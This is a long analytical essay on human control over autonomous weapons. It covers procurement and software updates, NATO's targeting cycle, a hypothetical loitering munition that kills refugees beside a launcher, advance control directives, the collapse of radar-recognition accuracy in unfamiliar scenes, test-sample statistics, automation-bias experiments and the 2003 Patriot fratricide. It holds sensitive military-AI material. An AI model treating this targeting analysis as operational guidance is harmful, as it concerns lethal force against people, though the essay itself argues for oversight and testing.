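Testers determine how much anyone will know about the munition. If they never fly it in dust, the commander cannot look up how often it makes mistakes in dust, and she will not have time to find out before a battle.

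Legal reviewers can attach conditions to their approval, such as limiting the munition to use in open country. But they approve only the version they examined, and the supplier may change the software every few weeks. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI point out that the treaty duty to review "new" weapons doesn't define the word, so it is unclear when an update requires another review. If nobody orders another review, the commander cannot conduct it herself.

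Goussac and Boulanin focus mainly on procurement, which they divide into six phases, from assessing what the armed forces need to reviewing what they bought. They argue that buyers often determine how people can oversee a system and how well they can interpret its output. The contract also sets what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for which failures. If it gives the armed forces no right to test updates, they will have to rely on the supplier's claims about them. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to ask whether they need AI for the task at all, to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and to make clear who is responsible for each decision.

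Many governments are trying to buy military technology faster. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. By contrast, companies such as Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that they measure AI product development in weeks or months. Since 2024 the British defence ministry has limited digital programmes to three years and equipment programmes to five. The ministry aims to field a basic version quickly and improve it with experience.

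This could strengthen human control, because the army could add the missing radio link to the second version. It could also make it harder to tell who is responsible. If a different official approves each of a dozen updates, perhaps nobody has accepted the weapon as a whole. Goussac and Boulanin warn that fast, repeated purchases might fragment accountability in this way. They relied on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and found it difficult to establish how states apply their responsible AI promises when buying, so their report is better evidence of where buyers could protect human control than of whether they do.

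Doctrine specifies who may launch the munition, whose approval they need and how much training they receive. A field commander can set stricter rules than doctrine requires, but she cannot give her operators weeks of training that doctrine did not include.

### The targeting cycle

Once the army has the munition, its staff decide where to use it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes how they do this. Its author, Merel Ekelhof, is a legal researcher whose work the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned. She talked to over fifty practitioners, attended targeting courses and observed exercises. NATO's targeting cycle has six phases, and the right-hand column of the table uses her description to identify what people in later phases cannot easily correct.

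| Phase | Who decides what | What is hard to put right later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | NATO's member states set the aims and approve broad sets of targets; the joint force commander turns these into tasks | A vague aim, which leaves the staff unsure which targets would serve it |
| 2. Target development | Analysts study candidates, others check the intelligence and the law, and the commander approves a list in order of priority | A mistake about what a target is or who uses it |
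| 3. Choice of weapon | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | An estimate that overlooked people who would be there |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The joint force commander gives final approval and assigns each target to a unit, with any restrictions | A risk known to the staff that they never passed on to the unit |
| 5. Planning and execution | The unit plans the details; its crews find, track and attack the target | The release or launch, if nobody can recall the weapon |
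| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the results, which inform the next round of objectives | Evidence that nobody collected |

The phases overlap and repeat. In phase 5 the unit repeats much of the earlier work in more detail, so it has a chance to catch mistakes. But some work takes too long to repeat. Analysing how an oil refinery functions can take months, and a strike on the wrong part may start a fire that endangers the population. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90% of targeting, well before anyone fires. The full cycle does not apply to self-defence, where crews have no time for it.

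*Autonomous weapons* (2018), her post on the ICRC's blog, illustrates how little of this work is left to the person who releases the weapon. The post does not represent the ICRC's official position. In its example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The staff have approved the target, estimated a low risk to civilians and supplied the coordinates. The pilot flies to within range and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer indicates the best moment. The bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot typically does not see the compound and never analyses whether the attack is lawful.

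Taken alone, the pilot resembles the man who presses a button when a bulb lights up, but Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to look only at the pilot. She calls the arrangement distributed control and proposes asking whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. In her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she concludes that meaningful human control is not the only or the best way to characterise the human role.

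Her example shows that people can exercise control without being present at the end of an attack. But because it is a reconstruction of a routine mission, it cannot show how carefully real staffs check their targets, and the quality of distributed control depends on those checks. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) observes that the organisational and human side of targeting gets far less attention than the technology.

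### Planned at noon, carried out at three

Some states conclude that they can exercise most of the necessary judgement long before a launch. Australia described such a "system of control" in 2019. It begins with design under government policy, continues through testing and training, and ends with separate decisions to deploy and to employ a weapon. The system keeps an auditable record of these decisions. Israel defended a similar view in the Geneva debate over the order of "control" and "judgment", and Norway argued against it.

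Some evidence supports looking beyond the launch. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that a narrow focus on who pulls the trigger will fail to protect civilians. It recommended a safety net of good targeting practice, policy and testing. Critics of life-cycle control can accept this, since they object to treating earlier checks as a substitute for someone judging the attack itself.

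Suppose a commander decides at noon to send the munition that attacks rocket launchers to a disused quarry and the surrounding woods. Intelligence suggests that crews hide launchers there in the afternoon, and an aerial photograph taken at eleven shows no civilians. At two an operator launches the munition, with orders to let it attack any launcher it finds. At three it finds one and dives. By then a bus full of people fleeing a nearby town has parked beside the launcher, and the explosion kills six of them.

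A defender of life-cycle control can name many people who exercised judgement. Engineers chose the target profile, reviewers approved the munition for open country, analysts studied the quarry, and the commander weighed the risk at noon. Whether she acted lawfully depends on what she could reasonably expect, not on what happened. If she considered the whole period from two o'clock and had good reason to think the quarry would stay empty, then somebody did judge this attack, though earlier than critics want.

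But all of them may have done their jobs properly without anyone having made that judgement. The engineers assumed that commanders would keep the munition away from civilians. The analysts estimated the harm from the photograph, the commander trusted their estimate, and the operator trusted her approval. Nobody asked whether the quarry would still be empty at three. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, defends using autonomous weapons within the targeting cycle, provided that people decide when and how to use them under the conditions at the time, which at noon included an empty quarry.

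After the staff approved the F-16's target, people could also have moved into the compound. But the staff had studied that particular compound, headquarters may be able to reach the pilot until the bomb is released, and the bomb then falls for perhaps a minute. The munition searches for an hour, and nobody has chosen the particular launcher it will hit.

Where control failed depends on when the army learned about the bus. If a report came in at half past one, a phone call to the operator would have been enough, but nobody had the job of making it. If the report came at half past two, only a radio link could have helped, and the officers who wrote the requirements had left that out years before. Proponents of life-cycle control are right to stress the officers' decision, which mattered more than anything the operator did. But that decision left nobody in control at half past two, so it would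 be odd to count it as an exercise of control over this attack. If nobody ever saw the bus, more checkers would have made no difference, and the question is whether a photograph taken at eleven could justify a search at three.

The two positions are compatible if many people prepare the attack and one person judges it as a whole. She would need to know what the others had assumed, how long each assumption was likely to hold, and how to cancel the launch. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, the commander decides whether to use an autonomous weapon in a particular operation, and the law already requires her to have the relevant information. In a large campaign, though, she may approve dozens of targets in one sitting, and she could end up relying on everyone else's work instead of judging each attack herself.

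### The analogy with a patrol

Suppose a commander sends ten soldiers to a quarry with orders to destroy any launcher they find. She does not choose which launcher they attack, when they attack or what shots they fire, and if their radio fails, she cannot call them back. Few people would say she had lost control of the attack. Defenders of autonomous weapons ask why she should need more control over a munition than over soldiers, since a munition never disobeys, gets tired or takes revenge.

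Armies deliberately give soldiers this freedom. Under mission command, which the German army called *Auftragstaktik*, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and lets her subordinates choose the method, because events seldom follow the plan. In her chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She also quotes the lawyer Rain Liivoja and his colleagues, who argue that a device can remain under command when its user is far away in space and time, as long as an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour.

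But the patrol would have seen the bus. Their orders did not mention buses, but they knew why the commander wanted the launchers destroyed and that she did not want to kill refugees. They could have waited, moved the passengers away or gone home. Mission command relies on this understanding of purpose, which lets a commander safely leave much unsaid. The munition can act only on its target profile and the limits she set.

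Soldiers can also refuse orders, and the law expects them to disobey manifestly unlawful ones. A patrol therefore provides some check on a bad commander, while the munition works just as reliably when the launch order is criminal. If the launcher's crew surrender, soldiers can take them prisoner, and a court can punish a soldier who shoots them.

Each of these points has a reply. Soldiers misunderstand orders, panic, and sometimes murder prisoners. Many obey unlawful orders, and armies often fail to prosecute those who do. Engineers could also program the munition to abort if it detects a bus, and it might hold fire more consistently than frightened soldiers would. That would have saved the passengers if someone had anticipated a bus. Recognizing an ambulance, or a tarpaulin with families sheltering under it, would require separate instructions or more general software. A software mistake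 is also likely to affect every copy of the munition, whereas one soldier in a patrol may notice what the others missed.

The commander remains responsible for a munition's strike, but the legal route to punishing her is different. A commander can normally be guilty of her soldiers' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so she has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors would have to show that her own decision to launch was criminal, which is difficult if she honestly expected the quarry to be empty.

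The analogy supports the claim that a commander can control an attack without approving each shot or even being in contact. It also implies that commanders have a duty to understand the forces and weapons they use, which its defenders mention less often. An officer who sent out a patrol without knowing whether they had any training would be at fault, and so would one who launched a munition whose limits she did not understand.

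The analogy fails where a commander can accept giving soldiers freedom because they use their own judgement. That judgement adds little in an attack on a warship in an empty sea, and a commander may reasonably trust a torpedo about as much as a crew. Near a town from which people are fleeing, a patrol can deal with events that its commander did not foresee, but a munition can do so only if its designers foresaw them or a person can still intervene.

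### Advance control directives

Devitt accepts that a commander must do more of her thinking beforehand when she sends out a machine. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do while she cannot reach it or react in time. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she would refuse if she became unable to decide.

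Devitt proposes that a commander prepare a directive for an autonomous system with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would work through simulations that slow down fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed up slow ones, such as underwater vehicles on long patrols, so that people could follow and judge what the system was doing. The directive would describe the system and the conditions it can handle, the missions and behaviour the commander authorises, her goals and attitude to risk, and the records the system must keep. It would also separate what the manufacturer is responsible for from what the commander authorised. It would have to spell out many more options, and the events that trigger them, than orders to soldiers, which leave room for interpretation. Devitt argues that a state that thinks using a particular weapon is justified should have such a document to justify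 the use and allow others to scrutinise it, though she does not endorse any particular weapon herself.

A directive for the quarry would have had to state how old the photograph could be at launch, who would check for new reports, and what the munition should do if a civilian vehicle appeared. Whoever wrote it at noon would have had to consider these questions, which nobody considered in the example. Writing it would also have revealed the missing radio link while the commander could still choose another weapon.

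Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and earlier conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She answers that armies can restrict machines to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will keep to its instructions. The restriction is a good answer for a torpedo sent against a ship, one of her less controversial examples. In the quarry case, it amounts to advice to choose a different weapon, and a munition that keeps to its original instructions is a drawback once the bus has arrived.

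A doctor or relative is usually at the bedside to interpret a patient's directive, but nobody accompanies the munition to interpret the commander's. A patient also accepts risks to herself, whereas the commander accepts them on behalf of the people on the bus. Devitt answers the objection that commanders do not share the danger by arguing that they risk legal responsibility and lasting moral injury. Those risks give a commander a reason to be careful, but the passengers still have no say in the decision.

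The medical comparison is more useful for judging how much a signature proves. A patient's directive may be invalid if her doctors misled her or told her too little. Devitt argues that a commander who receives partial information to suit somebody's agenda likewise cannot be fully responsible for what she authorises. If a supplier hid the fact that the munition fails in dust, or the staff left it out of the briefing, part of the responsibility would move to whoever withheld the information. Before treating the signed directive as proof of control, an investigator would have to find out what the testers knew and whether anyone had told the commander.

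## Knowing what the weapon will do

Even when nobody hides anything from a commander, she can foresee an attack only if the testers found out the right things about the weapon. For the munition that searches for truck-mounted rocket launchers, she needs to know what its sensor responds to, which may be any long tube on a truck bed. She also needs to know when the sensor fails, perhaps in dust or at steep downward angles, and what the munition does when a match is uncertain. It might attack the best match, keep circling, or destroy itself over empty ground.

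The Harpy attacks radars whose signals match a library of signatures that people compiled. When software has learned to recognise launchers from pictures, nobody has a comparable list of what it will treat as a target.

### Predictable and understandable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability, which people often confuse. A system is predictable to the extent that people can foresee what it will do, and understandable to the extent that they can explain why it does it.

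Anyone can explain why a landmine went off, but the soldier who laid it could not foresee whom it would kill or when. Conversely, a ship-defence gun with learned software might fire at every incoming missile and at nothing else in thousands of tests over open sea. Its crew could then predict it well in those conditions, although its engineers might be unable to say which features of a radar track made it fire.

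The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. Soldiers need to predict its behaviour reliably, which he thinks they can do without a full explanation. The campaign group Article 36 holds that users who do not understand a system well enough will lose the ability to predict it. Wood's view fits conditions that the army has tested thoroughly, where past results are a good guide. In other conditions, the commander has to reason from how the weapon works, which is impossible if nobody understands it.

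Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) point out in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that both qualities depend on the user's ability to understand the system and on the surroundings, as well as on the weapon, so a manufacturer cannot certify a munition as predictable once and for all. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked the Geneva group to restore a requirement that effects be predictable and explainable "to those responsible for their use". The July draft had contained similar requirements before the last-day deletions in September. Human Rights Watch's wording is useful because it specifies who has to understand the effects, and an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help a commander.

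### Learning from examples

Engineers train the software to recognise a launcher from labelled pictures, not from a written description. A training program adjusts the software's internal settings until its answers match the labels. The software can do this using any regular difference between pictures with different labels, including the ground the vehicles stand on.

Experiments with radar images show that software can often identify a vehicle without seeing it. Synthetic aperture radar builds images of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, an American set of such images showing ten kinds of military vehicle, and good software now scores about 99%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each image, leaving only a narrow frame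 of ground, and trained a network on the result. It identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With only the vehicle visible, the network scored 98.5%.

That result shows that the ground in an image can reveal what the target is, but not that ordinary networks rely on it. To test whether they do, Shaya used a newer set of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle and trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. When Shaya hid the surroundings in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had caused some of the errors, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Buildings and trees also hide parts of a vehicle and add echoes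 of their own.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the newer set, had already tested several kinds of change one at a time. The table shows how the same type of network scored under each change. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| What changed between training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves | 83.1% |
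| Viewing angle: training at 15° below the horizontal, tests at 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Direction the vehicle faces: training on a 60° range, tests on the rest | 21.1% |
| Scene | 16.5% |

Switching to another radar band lowered the network's score by less than eight percentage points, while moving from bare ground to a city or a wood lowered it by almost eighty. An operator could hardly have predicted the size of these drops from a description of the software. A high score in familiar conditions did not ensure a high score in new ones either. The network that did best in familiar conditions, with 96.4%, scored 19.5% in new scenes, while one that scored 89.1% in familiar conditions reached 33.6%. An army that chose between them by the usual test would have picked the one that did worse on unfamiliar ground.

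Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle while keeping the number of training images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Viewing angle matters for a munition that circles at one height and then dives, because it sees the truck from several angles in a single attack.

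A commander cannot learn from these figures how often a weapon would strike the wrong vehicle. The networks had to tell 40 vehicle models apart, and confusing one car with another would not matter for a munition that attacks only launchers. Shaya's paper is also a preprint by one author, although Liu and colleagues found a similar collapse in accuracy in new scenes. The experiments are still good evidence that accuracy in one place can be a very poor guide to accuracy in another.

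Camera images from a real war show the same unevenness. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a test in which a general-purpose classifier sorted 289 pictures of vehicles, cut from three public videos from Ukraine, into groups such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, and the researchers attribute the differences to video quality. The sample is small, and a purpose-built system should do better because this one was not trained for the task. But a commander who knew only the classifier's average score would have badly overestimated its accuracy on the third video.

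### Enemies, updates and confidence scores

Besides using decoys, the enemy can cover a launcher with netting or put the rockets on a farm trailer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes changes in the surroundings from changes in the categories, such as the appearance of a new kind of object. The farm trailer is a new kind of object, so training the software on pictures of the old launchers in every kind of weather would not have prepared it for the trailer.

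Updates can make a weapon behave unexpectedly even if the enemy does nothing. Shaya simulated an incomplete picture library, in which most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not. At a 45° gap, accuracy on the missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. The network mistook most pictures of the missing types for types it had seen from that angle. An army that adds new pictures of enemy launchers, but none of local farm trucks, might therefore make its munition better at finding launchers but also more likely to attack farm trucks.

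Designers can program a munition to hold fire when its recognition software is unsure. The software usually attaches a confidence score to each answer, so they might allow an attack only above 95%. This works if the score drops when the software is likely to be wrong, but often it does not drop enough. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines methods that estimate a detector's accuracy from its own outputs, without anyone checking the answers. One common group of these methods tends to overstate accuracy when conditions change. A rule to hold fire when unsure is still worth having, but the commander should not count on it in a place where nobody has tested the munition.

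### What a clean test record proves

UNIDIR acknowledged in the press release for its 2020 study *Mystery Machines* that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold of predictability. There is a simple calculation for one narrow question, how often a weapon makes a given mistake.

Suppose testers show the munition civilian trucks and count a failure whenever it identifies one as a launcher. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

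(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a mistake, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 error-free trials, and for one in ten thousand, about 30,000. If one mistake occurs, they need about 475 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

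A run of 300 tests without an error would put an upper bound of 1% on a munition's error rate. That was the error rate in the earlier search for launchers, so the tests would not rule out a munition that does about as badly.

The trials must also be independent. Flying past the same ten trucks thirty times gives testers 300 results but much less information than flying past 300 different trucks, because software that recognises a truck once will probably recognise it again. For a similar reason, Shaya did not divide images at random between training and testing. Pictures of one vehicle from similar angles are nearly identical, so a random division would put almost the same picture in both sets.

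Most importantly, the bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. Suppose 290 of the 300 took place in clear weather and ten in dust. The ten clean trials in dust rule out only failure rates above about 26%. If the army wants the 1% bound separately for every combination of four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and four viewing angles, it has 48 combinations to test and needs 14,400 clean trials. Simulated trials are cheaper, but they are evidence about the weapon only if someone has checked the simulator against real flights. Alblas and colleagues say that testing every possible input is not feasible for software of this kind.

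UNIDIR (2021) calls the failures that remain "known unknowns", both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Spazian and colleagues see a paradox here for accountability. It may be unfair to blame a commander for a specific fault she could not have foreseen, yet she knew that all autonomous systems fail somehow. If testers have told her that the failure rate is below 1% in conditions like today's, she accepts a risk of a known size. If they have never tested such conditions, she does not know the size of the risk, which is more a reason to hold back than an excuse afterwards.

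### Keeping the weapon that was tested

The software should not learn during a mission. If it does, the 3,000 trials tested a different version from the one in use. The December 2025 Geneva draft limits changes to mission parameters, but this may not be strict enough. A munition could keep the same area, hour and target label, "rocket launcher", but begin counting trucks carrying pipes as launchers. A clear rule would ban any change to the recognition software between launch and impact.

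The drawback of freezing a munition's software is that the munition will attack the tenth decoy as readily as the first. To learn from the first, it would need feedback that the target was a decoy, and after launch there may be nobody to provide it. Without that feedback, it would be training on its own guesses. An army can instead bring the recordings home, correct the labels, retrain the software and test it again before the next mission.

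Commanders can also restrict the weapon to conditions that testers have covered, which often means narrowing the area of use. They need a list of the conditions that matter, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that terrain and viewing angle matter much more than radar band. The ICRC singled out the July draft's requirement to test in realistic and variable environments as essential to meaningful control. The requirement also helps the army, because wider testing lets a commander use the weapon in more places.

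Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts from zero after every update. No army will fly 3,000 trials every few weeks, so engineers will mostly replay recorded images, which is quick and catches many faults. But if they run the same images after every update and fix whatever goes wrong, the software gradually becomes good at those images and the test loses its value. Shaya used each test set only once. Armies could do the same by holding back fresh recordings for each major version, and could also fly a smaller number of live trials in the conditions that changed most.

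Operators also need to see the software's failures. A day looking at the farm vehicles it mistook for launchers would probably teach them more than an accuracy figure. Finding the pattern in such mistakes takes a lot of manual work, which Alblas and colleagues tried to automate. Their method groups similar pictures and uses a second AI model to describe what each group has in common. With photographs of dogs, it detected faults that the researchers had added, such as snow or blocked-out strips. With military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the results justify full automation yet.

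### Are soldiers any more predictable?

Nobody can foresee exactly what a frightened soldier will do, either. The ethicist Wendell Wallach writes in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable and everything else is a matter of degree. Machines have some advantages over soldiers, because testers can put one piece of software through thousands of trials and engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy.

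A commander's knowledge of people is harder to replace. She has been tired and frightened herself, so she can guess that a sentry will make more mistakes at dusk, in fog or after two nights without sleep. She would not guess that a munition's accuracy in identifying a truck depends on the soil under it. A soldier also usually knows when he is unsure and can tell her so over the radio.

A fair test would show soldiers and software the same pictures from places new to both, and count the mistakes. If the soldiers' accuracy also fell from 97% to 23%, the defenders would have a much better case.

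## Why operators approve what the machine proposes

The operator who approved the farmland drone's strike after six seconds was there to catch mistakes that testing had missed. A rule that a person must approve every attack protects civilians only if that person would refuse when the software is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people refuse in such cases, first in cockpits and more recently with soldiers.

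### Two errors and their lookalikes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt. The software labels a tractor "armoured vehicle", and the operator approves the strike although a careful look at the picture would have shown her the mistake. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The software marks only vehicles, and the operator overlooks three people walking along a hedge at the edge of the screen.

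Complacency is closely related to automation bias. A complacent operator assumes that the system is working and stops watching it properly, while a biased one may see contrary evidence but give it too little weight. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners.

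Rubber-stamping, or formal approval without real review, can happen even when operators don't trust the machine. An operator ordered to clear forty targets an hour may doubt every label and approve it anyway, as may one whose standing procedure is to accept any label above a certain confidence score. Training her to be more sceptical would not help, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the orders. Anyone judging the approvals of software-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran also has to separate the effects of trust in the software from the effects of orders.

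### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The best evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports a May 2025 experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy. The researchers asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten more with some features obscured and 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change her answer. Recommendations were right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

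The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These figures understate how often they followed wrong advice when they received it, because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible, but it also means that a supplier's exaggerated claims could mislead them. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser had no better record than the other.

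Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap between the groups, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part before most people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52% of their practice answers right, against 77% for the cadets. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The civilians came from a larger survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be in between. They combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. After advice from the algorithm, people at the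 bottom of the index changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

This curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The 2026 comparison, which isolated wrong advice, found no significant effect of AI background, though it used far fewer trials and did not test for a curve.

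### Higher rates in other experiments

People followed bad advice much more often in some other experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation identified figures as enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified someone as a civilian ally, which is the safer tendency.

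Professional experience only partly protected radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

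| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. In one respect the design is closer to military use than the aircraft surveys are, because an army will normally field software that has already earned some trust.

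*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that did most to establish automation bias as a subject. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only the instruments, and they did better. The students with the computer missed events that it did not announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rate was far below the other group's.

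Better software can make operators more likely to approve its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a targeting program mislabels 10 vehicles in 100 and its operator catches half of the errors, so 5 get through. An improved version mislabels 1 in 100, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only a tenth of the errors, so about 0.9 in 100 get through. Civilians are much safer, but the operator now adds almost no protection, and an army would be wrong to count her approval as a second safeguard.

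### People also reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm's advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 520 trials with such advice in total, and the percentages are based on 516. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice.

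There is other evidence of distrust. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with an AI partner, participants missed a chance to benefit from the AI 3.9% of the time and let it mislead them 1.7% of the time. The paper also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, with large differences between settings. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), an experiment on undersea threats, participants relied on the automatic cues to a reasonable degree. The cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

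Military writers often cite the Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner as a case of a crew rejecting a correct machine, but the crew may have misread the machine's data without distrusting it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, supports a more limited claim. The official investigation found that Aegis supplied accurate altitude data showing the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings.

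The danger of distrusting the machine depends on what it has proposed. An operator who wrongly rejects the label "armoured vehicle" lets a tank escape. If she wrongly dismisses a warning that civilians are beside the tank, she may kill them. In most experiments, the two mistakes count equally.

### What experiments cannot show about combat

Survey participants are not under fire, nobody dies if they are wrong, and no commander is waiting for their answers. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while Patriot crews may watch a screen for weeks before anything happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

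Respondents in the aircraft surveys also gave their own answer before they received any advice. The drone operator, by contrast, sees the label together with the picture, so the label may influence what she notices. The surveys could not measure omission errors either, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants always received a prompt before they could correct anything. Since half the advice was wrong, the surveys provide little evidence about an operator whose software has been right 500 times in a row.

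The researchers also rightly left the harder rounds out of their count of automation bias, because one of the three features was completely hidden and respondents could not check the advice. Operators in war often face this situation. If they then follow wrong advice, the cause may be bad luck or a bad procedure, and vigilance would not reveal the mistake.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on the system for over 35 years and later led the Army's study of its crews. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other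 objects at that height could be mistaken for a warhead, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Crews were at first told not to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed, although FlightGlobal reported that it seemed to the airmen to be working.

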